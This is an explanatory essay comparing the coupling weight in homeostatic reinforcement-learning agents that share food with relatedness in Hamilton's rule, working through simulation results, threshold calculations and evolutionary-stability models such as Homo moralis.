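# Coupling strength and relatedness: can altruism between homeostatic agents survive selection?

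## What do coupling strength and relatedness measure?

A homeostatic agent tries to keep internal variables, such as energy, near a set point. Animals do this with body temperature and blood sugar, and researchers have built artificial agents, mostly simulated, that learn to do the same. Some of these agents also count a partner's deficit as partly their own, so they sometimes hand over food they could have eaten. How readily an agent does this depends on its coupling weight, the number that sets how much the partner's deficit counts.

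Hamilton's rule, an older account from evolutionary biology, gives the condition under which natural selection spreads a trait that makes its carriers help others to their own disadvantage. The rule weights the recipient's gain by relatedness. Coupling strength occupies the same place in a very similar formula, but this doesn't show that the two weights measure the same thing, or that help between agents coupled at 0.5 would survive selection as help between siblings can.

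### Drive and coupling

The standard formal treatment of homeostatic motivation comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward, and Keramati and Gutkin asked where the reward comes from. They treat the state of a body as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable. The drive, D, is a number that grows as this point moves away from the set point. Reward is the fall in drive that an outcome produces:

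reward = D before the outcome − D after it

Suppose an agent regulates only energy, with a set point of 10 and a current level of 6, and its drive is the gap between them, which is 4. A meal of 3 units raises energy to 9 and cuts the drive to 1, so the reward is 3. If the agent eats the same meal again, its energy overshoots to 12 and the drive rises from 1 to 2, so the meal acts as a punishment. The value of food therefore depends on the agent's current energy level. Keramati and Gutkin also allow the drive to curve upwards, so that each further unit of deficit adds more to the drive than the last. The same mouthful is then worth more to a hungry agent than to a nearly sated one, which will matter once agents in different states can pass food to each other.

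Keramati and Gutkin proved that collecting reward, defined this way, amounts to staying healthy if an agent discounts the future, counting later rewards for somewhat less than earlier ones. The behaviour that earns the most reward then also minimises the discounted sum of the agent's deviations from its set point. Without discounting, the equivalence fails, because an agent could drift far from its set point and lose nothing as long as it corrected the deviation later.

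Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, extended this scheme to pairs of agents. They added the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D_self + w × D_partner

The coupling weight, w, is how much a partner's drive counts in an agent's own drive. Other authors write it as lambda or alpha. At w = 0, the partner's condition has no effect on the agent's reward, even if the agent can observe it. At w = 0.5, the value Yoshida and Man used, a partner's deficit weighs half as much as an equal deficit in the agent. At w = 1, the two weigh the same, so the agent has as much reason to relieve its partner's hunger as its own.

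In Yoshida and Man's simplest environment, an agent's energy is either High or Low, and its drive is about 0.05 when High and 3.0 when Low. If an agent is High and its partner is Low, the agent's coupled drive is 0.05 at w = 0, about 1.55 at w = 0.5 and about 3.05 at w = 1. At w = 1, the agent is motivated almost as if its own energy were Low. A weight of 1 represents equal concern only if both drives use the same scale, as they do in this model. It would not if one agent's drive ran from 0 to 3 and the other's from 0 to 300.

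Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, uses the same weighted sum in a smaller, hand-specified agent, but counts only a shortfall of energy, not a surplus, as distress. That agent's planner scores only the agent's own predicted internal state. Neither model contains a separate goal of helping. When an agent helps, it does so because its partner's deficit is part of the quantity it is trying to reduce.

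### Fitness and Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule uses a different unit, fitness, which is the number of copies of a variant that reach the next generation or round of selection, whatever the variant is motivated to seek. For animals, biologists usually count offspring. For artificial agents, the count depends on the selection procedure. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011), a simulated robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to the points it had gained from food items.

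In this vocabulary, a behaviour is altruistic when it lowers the actor's fitness and raises someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that no conscious intention to help is necessary. Rubin's examples in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024) include a hybrid cotton plant whose growth is so stunted that it leaves no offspring but also takes no space from members of its parent species. Whether an agent with a large coupling weight is an altruist in this sense depends on how its gifts affect the number of copies it leaves.

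Altruism of this kind looks self-defeating, since those who have the trait pay for it. Hamilton's rule says when it can spread all the same:

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, r must exceed one third. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, wrote the same condition as a minimum gain: for each unit of fitness the altruist loses, the relative must gain more than 1/r units. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so this trait spreads when its carriers direct the help at them (3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than 1). Half-siblings have a relatedness of one quarter, so the trait would die out if its carriers helped only them (3 × 1/4 = 0.75, which is less than 1).

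### What relatedness counts

Relatedness, r, is how much more likely a carrier of a trait is than a non-carrier to interact with another carrier. It is a statistic of who interacts with whom, although figures like one half make it look like a fact about family trees.

Suppose that half of a large population carries the 3-for-1 helping trait and that everyone interacts in pairs. Suppose also that 70 per cent of carriers are paired with another carrier, compared with 30 per cent of non-carriers. The difference, 0.4, is r. A carrier receives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average and gives up 1, for a net gain of 1.1. A non-carrier receives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average and gives up nothing. Carriers therefore gain 0.2 more than non-carriers, which equals rb − c, or 0.4 × 3 − 1.

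If the same population is paired at random, carriers and non-carriers both meet a carrier half the time. Both receive 1.5 on average, so carriers trail by the full cost of 1. Increasing b doesn't change this gap, because random pairing gives both types the same average benefit. Boyd and Schonmann (2019), in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, take the core of Hamilton's idea to be that altruism depends on assortment, which is any process, kinship or otherwise, that makes like more likely to meet like.

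*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) gives a general definition of r that uses a score for each individual's trait. r is the covariance between an individual's score and its partner's, divided by the variance of the scores. For a trait that is either present or absent, this ratio equals the difference between the two percentages.

Kinship produces assortment because relatives inherit copies of the same genes. If a gene is rare, a carrier's sister has an even chance of carrying it too, while a stranger almost certainly lacks it. But the help has to go to the sister. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Birch, in *Relatedness and altruism*, says Haldane should have added that he must be able to recognise the brothers with perfect reliability. Relatedness is only as dependable as the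 mechanism that maintains it, whether that is kin recognition or a tendency to stay close to one's birthplace.

Some of these mechanisms do not depend on family ties. In a case Birch describes, fire ant queens with a certain gene give off a characteristic odour, and workers with the gene spare those queens and decapitate the others. Biologists call this a greenbeard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. Because the gene directs a benefit to its own carriers, r for that gene is positive whether or not the ants are close kin.

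Relatedness is a property of a population, not a feeling or anything else inside an agent. Waibel and colleagues set it by choosing which genomes shared a group: a random mixture gave r = 0 and eight clones gave r = 1. Their robots were all alike and had no memory of past encounters, so no robot could treat a clone differently from a stranger. If every agent in a population carries the trait, the variance in van Veelen's ratio is zero, so r is undefined. Even if two agents run identical copies of one trained network, r between them is undetermined until we know what the others carry and whom they meet.

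Van Veelen notes that biologists agree on the short formula, rb > c, for traits whose effects on fitness are linear and independent, so that an act of help is worth the same whatever the recipient does. Where effects combine, r alone can be too little to predict whether a trait spreads. Boyd and Schonmann show this with a joint project that succeeds only if enough members of a group contribute. Suppose groups have five members, carriers of the contributing trait are rare, and the project needs at least four contributors. In one population, every carrier has exactly one other carrier in its group. In another, a quarter of carriers are in groups made up entirely of carriers, and the rest are the only carriers in their groups. Relatedness is one quarter in both. In the first population the project never succeeds, so contributing always lowers a carrier's fitness. In the second it succeeds for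 one carrier in four, and contributing spreads if b is more than four times c. Giving food to one partner at a time is closer to the simple case, although with the curved drive described above, the value of a meal can depend on who else has been giving.

### Invasion and stability

A variant can do well when common and badly when rare, or the reverse, so both cases matter. A rare variant invades if it becomes more common in a population where nearly everyone has some other trait. A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it does better than any rare alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits John Maynard Smith and George Price with bringing the idea into wide use in 1973. Under their full definition, if a rare variant does exactly as well against the common one as the common one does against itself, the common one must do better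 against the rare one than the rare one does against itself.

The 3-for-1 trait shows how much the outcome of selection depends on assortment. Under random pairing, each member of a population of helpers gets 3 − 1 = 2. A rare non-helper among them gets 3 and loses nothing, so it invades. In a population of non-helpers, everyone gets 0 and a rare helper gets −1. Only non-helping is therefore evolutionarily stable, even though everyone is better off in a population of helpers.

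If r is 0.4 throughout, both results reverse. A rare helper has a 40 per cent chance of meeting another helper, so it gets 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 on average, while non-helpers get 0. Once helpers are common, they still get 2 each, while a rare non-helper meets a helper only 60 per cent of the time and averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. But in real populations, r may change as a trait spreads. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, adds that knowing r is positive is not enough, because the process that generates relatedness can also affect whether a social trait is stable.

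The selfish variant is the rare alternative of most interest among coupled agents. It is like the others except that its coupling weight is lower, possibly zero. It can receive gifts from coupled partners and give fewer in return.

### Two inequalities of the same form

Suppose a homeostatic agent can give a unit of food to its partner, and that doing so leaves its own drive higher by 1 and its partner's lower by 3 than if it had eaten the food. The gift changes its coupled drive by 1 − 3w. At w = 0 the drive rises by 1 and the agent keeps the food. At w = 0.5 the drive falls by 0.5 and it gives the food away. The switch comes at w = 1/3, the same value that r had to exceed when help cost 1 and brought 3. In general, the agent helps when

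w × partner's gain > own loss

which is Hamilton's rule with w in the place of r. For an agent that plans ahead, the gain and the loss are the changes in drive it expects over the coming steps, but the form is the same.

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) defined inclusive fitness as an individual's own fitness, excluding whatever is due to its neighbours, plus its effects on those neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness. The coupled drive has the same form, adding a weighted share of another agent's state to the agent's own. In the companion paper, Hamilton summed up the theory by saying that an individual "will seem to value his neighbours' fitness against his own" according to relatedness. Hamilton's organisms need not actually value anything; they behave as if they did because lineages that behaved otherwise left fewer descendants. In a coupled agent,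 the valuation is an explicit number in its program.

A designer can also set w to any value. Its definition doesn't depend on who else carries the coupling, and the definition of r doesn't depend on what an agent finds rewarding. Changes in drive need not match changes in fitness either, since a meal that relieves a lot of hunger may add little to the number of copies an agent leaves. The inequality with w describes what an agent chooses, and the one with r describes which agents remain after selection. The question is whether selection, acting on agents that choose by the first inequality, would bring their coupling weights to the value of r in the second.

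## When does a coupled agent give up resources for its partner?

A coupled agent gives food away when w exceeds its own loss divided by its partner's gain. In the 3-for-1 example both quantities were fixed, but with a curved drive they change with every meal.

### The threshold with a squared drive

In two of Yoshida and Man's three environments, an agent's drive is the square of its distance from its set point. An agent 0.2 below its set point has a drive of 0.04, and an agent 0.6 below has a drive of 0.36, so three times the deficit produces nine times the drive.

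Suppose an agent with a deficit of 0.2 holds a piece of food worth 0.1, and its partner has a deficit of 0.6. If the agent eats, its deficit shrinks to 0.1 and its drive falls from 0.04 to 0.01, a reduction of 0.03. If it passes the food, the partner's deficit shrinks to 0.5 and the partner's drive falls from 0.36 to 0.25, a reduction of 0.11. The agent counts the partner's reduction at the weight w, so it passes the food when 0.11 × w is more than 0.03:

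w > 0.03 / 0.11 ≈ 0.27

At w = 0.5, passing is worth 0.055 to the agent and eating is worth 0.03, so it passes. At w = 0.2, passing is worth only 0.022, so it eats.

The same steps work for other deficits. Write x for the agent's deficit, y for the partner's and k for the energy in the food. Eating reduces the agent's drive by x² − (x − k)², which simplifies to k(2x − k). Passing reduces the partner's drive by k(2y − k). The agent therefore helps when

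w > (2x − k) / (2y − k)

as long as the partner's deficit is more than half a meal. Below that, the food would carry the partner further above its set point than it had been below it, and the gift would do harm.

The cost-benefit ratio moves with both agents' needs. If the partner's deficit stays at 0.6 and the food is still worth 0.1, the threshold rises steeply as the agent itself gets hungrier:

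| Agent's deficit | Drive reduction it forgoes | Partner's drive reduction | w must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.325 | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |

An agent only half a meal short of its set point gains nothing by eating, so any positive weight w on its partner is enough to make it give up the meal. An agent as hungry as its partner eats first unless w is above 1. If the agent's deficit is 0.6 and its partner's is 0.2, w would have to exceed 3.7 for the agent to give up the meal.

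Whether an agent gives food away therefore depends on both agents' deficits as well as on w. At w = 0.5, the agent in the table gives food away until its own deficit reaches 0.325 and then starts to eat. When deficits are large compared with a meal, the agent switches when its deficit is about w times its partner's, so w sets how much hungrier than itself it will let its partner become.

All this depends on the drive being curved. Keramati and Gutkin chose a curved drive partly to match experiments in which hungrier rats work harder for food. If the drive were equal to the size of the deficit, a meal would reduce it by the same amount in a starving agent as in a slightly hungry one. The threshold would then be 1 at every level of need, unless a meal was larger than the deficit. Some animals also give according to need. *Principles of cooperation across systems* reports that vampire bats in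 dire need are the most likely to receive blood from others.

Psychologists use the same weighted sum for people. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write a person's utility as the person's own welfare plus a weight times someone else's. If Alice can have 5 dollars for herself or give Bob 10, she gives when her weight towards him is above 0.5. Qi and colleagues point out that a single choice shows only which side of 0.5 her weight is on. If she keeps the money, she may value Bob's welfare a little under half as much as her own or wish him harm. The same limit applies to experiments on artificial agents that use one value of w. If the agents help, their weight was above the threshold for that task, but a much smaller weight might also have been enough.

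### Agents that learn to feed a partner

Yoshida and Man (2024) first described these experiments in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* and extended them in a 2025 paper. They modelled the simplest task on Frans de Waal's work with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food shares it through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. In the simulation, one agent, the possessor, has food at every step and chooses whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent, the partner, which can do nothing. An agent whose energy is High has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to Low at each step, and a Low agent stays Low until it gets food.

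Yoshida and Man varied whether the possessor could observe the partner's energy and whether the partner's drive counted in the possessor's own. This gave four conditions: neither feature, observation alone, coupling alone, and both. They set w to 0.5 in the two conditions with coupling and ran each condition 20 times.

A possessor with w = 0 has no reason to pass. The 2024 paper shows this by listing every possible change of state. Eating guarantees that the possessor's energy will be High at the next step, while passing always leaves some risk that it will be Low. Eating is therefore better for the possessor's own energy, however quickly energy runs down.

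The threshold formula also shows when a coupled agent should pass, at least if it looks one step ahead. An agent's drive is about 2.94 higher when it is Low than when it is High. If the possessor is High and the partner is Low, eating spares the possessor a one-in-ten chance of that increase, or about 0.29 on average, while passing lowers the partner's drive by the full 2.94. The threshold is therefore 0.1, and a possessor with w = 0.5 should pass. It should eat in the other cases, because the threshold is 1 if both are Low or both are High, and 10 if the possessor is Low and the partner is High.

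The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. Without coupling, possessors rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the partner, and episodes stayed short throughout training. With coupling, both agents kept their energy up and episodes lengthened towards the maximum of 2,000 steps. Coupled possessors that could observe the partner passed food mostly when the partner was Low. Coupled possessors that could not observe it passed food very often, and Yoshida and Man concluded that they were keeping the partner oversupplied. This is sensible on the one-step calculation, because a High possessor with w = 0.5 does better to pass once the chance that its partner is Low exceeds about 11 per cent, and two steps after a meal that chance is already 19 per cent.

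Helping takes more work in the grid environment. The possessor moves along a line of five positions, with food at the right end and the partner stuck at the left. To help, it has to pick up food, walk four steps, hand it over and walk back. Energy varies continuously, the drive is squared, and a piece of food is worth 0.1, as in the worked case above. Again, only coupled possessors learned to help. Yoshida and Man also ran a version in which the possessor had to infer the partner's energy from outward signals. In that version, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the possessor only observed its partner and well over 2,000 when it was coupled. At a loss of 0.003 per step, an unfed partner takes about 333 steps to fall from its set point to the limit, so the uncoupled possessors seem to have let their partners starve.

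In the grid, however, a coupled agent could help its partner without going hungry, though helping took some effort. Delivering food and walking back takes the possessor ten steps, and feeding itself takes two. One piece of food replaces what an agent uses up in 33 steps, so the possessor could keep both agents fed in little more than a third of its time.

In the third environment, a two-dimensional field, both agents can move, eat and give. Accidents sometimes cut an agent's energy to −0.7, leaving it unable to move until its partner brings food. The agent loses 0.001 energy per step and fails at −1, so its partner has about 300 steps to arrive. Yoshida and Man show a coupled agent collecting a food pellet, returning to an immobile partner and getting it moving again. Uncoupled agents did not learn to do this in 20 million steps of training. The outcome was the same in the 2024 version, where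 each piece of food was worth 0.3, three times as much as in 2025.

The agents in the field shared a single network and pooled their experience, so an uncoupled agent that learned to rescue others would have had a partner that rescued it in return. Uncoupled agents still did not learn to rescue, probably because the learning algorithm credits an action only with the rewards that the same agent later receives. The rescuer's own drive does not fall when its partner eats, so nothing reinforces the rescue.

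### A shared ending

In all three environments, the episode ends if either agent fails. The partner's survival therefore affects how well the possessor does, whether or not the two are related. This is true even in the two simpler tasks, where the partner never gives the possessor anything.

An agent that benefits from its partner's survival has a stake in the partner, and that stake can be reason enough to help. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, models two organisms that trade favours over many rounds. If the trade brings an organism 2 units per round and should last ten more rounds, saving a dying partner is worth up to 20 units. This holds even if the partner never finds out who saved it, because the benefit comes from having the partner alive. The value shrinks as a good replacement becomes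 easier to find. Yoshida and Man's possessors could not replace their partners at all, so on Barclay's account only the value of a longer run should have limited their stake.

The uncoupled agents still did not learn to help, mostly because of how reward is defined. Reward is the fall in drive, so without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A possessor that is well fed when its partner starves has already earned nearly all the reward it can. A longer episode would bring small losses as its energy ran down and equal gains as it ate. Discounting changes the sum, but an early end still counts the same as staying at the final drive for ever, which is close to the best possible outcome for a well-fed agent.

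A coupled possessor is penalized at the end because its final drive includes its partner's. In the grid, a partner that starves has a drive of 1 at the moment of failure, which adds 0.5 to the possessor's drive when w = 0.5.

The possessor therefore stood to gain a longer run, which its reward did not measure. If a designer added a reward for every step survived, an uncoupled agent might learn to feed its partner for its own benefit. Selection could have a similar effect. If the agents that lasted longest left the most copies, a possessor that fed its partner would leave more copies than one that did not, even at r = 0. Such feeding would not be altruistic in the biologist's sense, since it would raise the helper's own fitness. Under such selection, a coupling weight above zero could spread without any assortment, because it leads agents to protect a partner they depend on.

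### A planner without a stake

Sanyal removed the shared ending, so the actor's episode continues if its partner dies. The agent does not learn, and its planner scores only the agent's own predicted state. In the one-step task, the possessor has one piece of food and an energy of 0.55, while its partner's energy is 0.20. The possessor can eat the food, pass it to the partner or do nothing.

Because the task is small, Sanyal could calculate the choice exactly for every coupling weight. The possessor eats when the weight is below about 0.91 and passes when it is above that. If it eats, it ends with an energy of 0.79 and its partner with 0.19. If it passes, it ends with 0.54 and its partner with 0.44. As in Yoshida and Man's experiments, a possessor that can read its partner's energy but has no coupling always eats.

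A threshold of 0.91 is high given how much worse off the partner is, probably mainly because this model measures distress as the shortfall itself rather than its square. With a plain shortfall, the threshold would be 1 if the food pushed neither agent past its set point, because the food is worth about 0.25 to either agent. The planner scores several internal signals that depend on the shortfall, not the shortfall itself, so the actual threshold is unlikely to be exactly 1. With a squared drive and a set point of 0.8, for example, the same energies would give a threshold of only about 0.26. Two agents with equal coupling weights can therefore behave quite differently if one has a more steeply curved drive. The threshold also differs between tasks. In Sanyal's longer task, a weight of 0.25 was enough when running costs were low.

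In that longer task, the possessor starts in the middle of a corridor, with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard between them. Without coupling, it fetches the food, eats it and then idles while the partner declines. With coupling, it carries the food the length of the corridor to the partner and hands it over at step 9 of 18. The rescue lowers the possessor's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raises the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27.

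Sanyal then ran lesion experiments on the agent. Switching off the coupling while leaving the planner and the available actions intact stopped the agent from helping in both tasks, as did feeding a wrong value for the partner's energy into the coupling channel. A sham lesion, which left the channel working, had no effect. The wrong-value result shows that not just any extra signal would make the agent generous, since it helped only when the coupling carried accurate information about its partner's need.

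The finding that observation alone did not lead agents to help is weaker evidence, as Sanyal acknowledges. At w = 0, the partner's energy does not enter the planner's score, so it could not have changed the choice. Yoshida and Man's learning agents could have learned to use the information, but their reward gave them almost nothing to gain by doing so. An agent with a different reward, for instance one that expected favours in return, could well help from observation alone.

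### What happens to the energy

Neither study selected among agents with different values of w. Yoshida and Man gave every coupled agent the same weight, and training changed the agents' networks but not w. Sanyal varied w by hand, one agent at a time, always with a passive partner. No agent in either study left more or fewer copies because of its weight, so a selfish variant could not spread.

The energies in Sanyal's tasks suggest how closely related agents would have to be for selection to favor helping. In the one-step task, passing takes 0.25 from the possessor and gives 0.25 to the partner, so the total is 0.98 whether or not the possessor passes. If fitness were proportional to final energy, b would equal c, and helping could not spread at any relatedness below 1. In the corridor, the possessor gives up 0.14 and the partner gains 0.25, so r would have to exceed 0.56. In the worked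 case with the squared drive, the food also gives the same amount, 0.1, to either agent, and the threshold is as low as 0.27 only because the drive puts more weight on the hungrier one.

Fitness need not be proportional to energy. If it depended on staying alive, a meal could be worth far more to a partner at 0.02 than to a possessor at 0.745, and b could be many times c. A curved drive would then be a fair guide to how the food affects each agent's fitness. If instead the agents with the most stored energy were copied, the same drive would lead a coupled agent to give away food at a loss, and this behavior would be selected against.

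## Which coupling weight does selection favour?

The coupling weight, w, determines whether an agent helps, and relatedness, r, determines whether helpers multiply. Changing w does not change r, but r determines which value of w selection favours.

### Deriving the favoured weight

Suppose agents meet in pairs and each has one opportunity to help the other. Helping gives the recipient 1 unit of fitness and takes c units from the helper, where c is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 on each occasion. If drive and fitness rise and fall together, an agent of weight w helps whenever c is below w.

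Such an agent helps on a fraction w of occasions. The costs it accepts run evenly from 0 to w and average w/2, so over all occasions it pays w × w/2, or w²/2. Its return depends on r. Compared with a selfish variant of weight zero, it is more likely by the amount r to have a partner with the same weight as itself, and such a partner provides help worth w on average. Its advantage over the selfish variant is therefore

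advantage = rw − w²/2

The advantage is largest when w = r. The table gives the advantage at three levels of relatedness, and the fitness each agent would gain if everyone had the same weight.

| w | Advantage at r = 0 | Advantage at r = 0.25 | Advantage at r = 0.5 | Gain if all agents have this w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.031 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
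| 0.75 | −0.281 | −0.094 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

At r = 0.25, a weight of 0.25 gains 0.031, a weight of 0.5 neither gains nor loses, and a weight of 1 loses 0.25. Hamilton's rule explains the pattern. With b = 1 and r = 0.25, selection favours an act of help if its cost is below 0.25. An agent of weight 0.25 performs exactly those acts. An agent of weight 0.5 also performs acts that cost between 0.25 and 0.5, and its losses on these cancel its gains on acts that cost less.

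The same sum works for any two weights, and it shows that a weight equal to r is evolutionarily stable. If everyone has that weight, a rare variant with weight w falls behind by (w − r)²/2, whether w is above or below r. If everyone has a weight of 0.5 and r is 0.25, any variant with a weight between 0 and 0.5 does better than the rest. Selection then lowers the weight to 0.25 and stops there.

This result requires some opportunities to have costs close to r, but the costs need not be evenly spread. If every opportunity had a cost of 0.1, agents with weights of 0.2 and 1 would behave identically, so selection could not favour one over the other. The agent with a weight of 1 would do worse only if some opportunities had higher costs.

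A designer might prefer w = 1, where the last column shows the largest gain, 0.5 per agent. At r = 0.25, selection would lower the weight to 0.25 and the gain to 0.219, a loss of more than half. Giving every agent a weight of 0.5 doesn't stop selection from lowering it. If the designer then pairs agents at random, r is zero for any new variant, and a selfish one starts with an advantage of 0.125. To keep the weight at 0.5, the designer would have to change the pairing, for instance by matching each agent with an exact copy of itself half the time.

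### Homo moralis

Economists have reached a more general result by modelling how preferences evolve. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews three decades of models in which individuals inherit preferences, act on them, and leave copies according to how those actions turn out. A coupling weight is a preference in this sense.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, modelled a large population whose members meet in pairs, with some assortment. Each individual knows how common the different types are but cannot see which type its partner is. Alger and Weibull allowed almost any preference, including spite and indifference to one's own success, and asked which one would resist invasion. The answer was a type they named Homo moralis, which maximises

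(1 − κ) × F(x, y) + κ × F(x, x)

Here F(x, y) is the fitness of an individual that does x when its partner does y. The first term is the individual's actual fitness, and the second is the fitness it would have if its partner also did x. The weight on the second term, κ, is called the degree of morality because the term resembles Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Homo moralis is purely selfish at κ = 0, and the stable value of κ is r.

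For the proof, suppose nearly everyone does x and a few variants do z. A variant meets another variant with probability r and an ordinary member of the population otherwise, so its average fitness is (1 − r) × F(z, x) + r × F(z, z). A Homo moralis with κ = r maximises this same quantity. If the whole population is of this type, its members already do what would give a rare variant the highest fitness, so a variant that does anything else does worse. A population that settles on some other behaviour is open to invasion. This includes a selfish population, if r is above zero and partners affect each other's fitness.

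Alger and Weibull also calculated r for several kinds of matching. For full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, r is one half, as in Hamilton's theory. If each sibling copies a parent with probability 0.8 and a random adult otherwise, r falls to 0.32, because both siblings have to copy a parent for the family tie to matter. Preferences can also be passed on without genes. If people learn their business values at school and 30 per cent of them go into partnership with a schoolmate, r for those values is 0.3.

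### Moralists and altruists

A coupled agent responds to its partner's actual state, like the altruists in economic models, who add a weighted share of the partner's fitness to their own. It differs from Homo moralis, which responds to an imagined case in which the partner copies it, though the two behave alike in many situations.

One-way giving, the task in most of the coupling experiments, is such a situation. In Alger and Weibull's version, chance makes one individual rich and the other poor, and the rich one decides how much to give. Homo moralis imagines that its partner follows the same rule, so it would receive the same gift if it were the poor one. It therefore weights the recipient's gain by κ, just as a coupled agent with w = κ would. Suppose the two start with 11 units and 1 unit, and fitness is the logarithm of wealth, so that each further unit adds less. The rich one then gives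 1.4 units at κ = 0.25 and 3 at κ = 0.5. Either way, the recipient ends up with κ times as much as the giver keeps.

They also agree when both partners put effort into something that benefits both. In an example from Alger, an individual that contributes x while its partner contributes y has fitness (m + ky)x − x², where m is the basic return on effort and k is how much the partner's effort adds to that return. With m = 10 and k = 0.5, selfish individuals contribute about 6.7 each, while altruists of weight 0.5 and moralists with κ = 0.5 both contribute 8. An altruist considering a little more effort counts half of the effect on its partner, while a moralist counts half of the effect that its partner's matching effort would have on itself. These effects are equal when both partners contribute the same amount.

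Altruists and moralists behave differently in the stag hunt. Each of two hunters chooses between hare, which is worth 1 whatever the other does, and stag, which is worth 3 if both choose it and nothing to a hunter who chooses it alone. Suppose r is 0.5 and everyone hunts hare. An altruist of weight 0.5 has no reason to switch, since it would lose its hare and its partner would be no better off. A moralist with κ = 0.5 does switch, because half of 3 is more than 1. Among the altruists, a few variants that always hunt stag would meet each other half the time and average 1.5 while the altruists got 1, so the altruists could be invaded, unlike the moralists.

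Alger shows that altruists can also settle on hunting stag only some of the time. If stag is worth 2 and r is 0.25, altruists of weight 0.25 can all end up hunting stag 40 per cent of the time, with an average payoff of 0.92. Variants that always hunt stag would average 1.1.

### The dispute over which type is more stable

In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) found a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem. Two individuals contribute to a joint project, and the larger contribution counts for more than the smaller. At r = 0.5, in one version of the project, moralists contribute 1.5 each and have a fitness of 3.75. A variant that switches at random between 1.45 and 1.55 has a slightly higher fitness, about 3.751, so it can invade. Akdeniz and colleagues also show that restricting the preferences variants may have would repair the theorem.

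*Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) raises a more serious objection. Alger and Weibull call a type stable if it does better than a rare variant in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of behaviours that neither type would want to change. Some versions of the joint project have an equilibrium only if individuals may randomise. If they may not, moralists count as stable without any comparison of fitness. Alger and Weibull had noticed this possibility and called it winning by "walk over".

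Allowing individuals to randomise closes the loophole, but the model must then specify how a moralist imagines its partner randomising. If a moralist tosses a coin to choose between a large and a small contribution, it could imagine a partner whose coin always lands the same way as its own, or one whose coin lands independently.

If a moralist imagines that its partner's coin lands the same way as its own, moralists and altruists can behave differently, and when they do, the altruists have higher fitness. In one case at r = 0.5, moralists always contribute 1.5, while altruists of weight 0.5 randomise between a larger and a smaller contribution. The project's outcome depends mostly on the larger contribution, so two unequal contributions tend to produce a better result than two middling ones. The altruists have higher fitness whether they are rare or common.

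If the moralist imagines separate coins, no variant can invade. But Akdeniz and colleagues prove that every equilibrium among such moralists is also an equilibrium among altruists of weight r, so most of the difference between the types disappears.

The stag hunt is consistent with this proof, because hunting stag is an equilibrium for both types. Altruists also have other equilibria, such as everyone hunting hare, and some of those can be invaded. Whether altruists of weight r count as stable depends on whether they must resist invasion in every equilibrium they could reach or only in their current one. The difference hardly matters for agents that hand food to a partner, and w = r is a good prediction for them. The prediction is weaker for tasks in which help is useless unless both partners provide it, because coupled agents could get stuck not helping.

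All these results assume that agents cannot see each other's preferences. When they can, the favoured weight may lie above or below r.

### When drive does not track fitness

In Alger's models an altruist puts weight on its partner's fitness, while a coupled agent puts weight on its partner's drive. The derivation of w = r assumed that a unit of drive is worth the same amount of fitness to both agents. If relief from hunger is worth twice as much fitness to the partner as to the helper, the favoured weight is 2r. In general,

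favoured w = r × (fitness value of the partner's relief / fitness value of the helper's relief)

where both values are per unit of drive.

This ratio can change from one meal to the next, in which case no single weight is right for every meal. With a squared drive and fitness that depends only on stored energy, for example, selection never favours giving away a meal when r is below 1, so the favoured weight is zero.

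### When benefits do not add up

The simple form of Hamilton's rule also assumes that help is worth the same whether or not the recipient helps too. Suppose instead that an agent gets an extra benefit, d, when both partners help. Only helpers can receive this extra, and only when they meet other helpers. If p is the share of helpers in the population, a helper meets another with probability r + (1 − r)p. In the generalised Hamilton's rule of van Veelen, helping spreads when

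r × b + [r + (1 − r)p] × d > c

The part in square brackets is the second term's own relatedness, and it rises as helpers become more common. Take b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.25. Without the extra benefit, helping dies out because rb = 0.75, which is less than c. With d = 0.6, the left side is 0.90 when helpers are rare and 1.125 when they make up half the population. Helping therefore declines if fewer than about 22 per cent of agents help and spreads if more do. A designer who started with a population of helpers could keep them, even though a few helpers could not spread among selfish agents.

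If help is worth less when both partners give it, d is negative and helpers can do well only while they are uncommon. With b = 5, d = −0.5, and c and r as before, helping spreads until a third of agents help.

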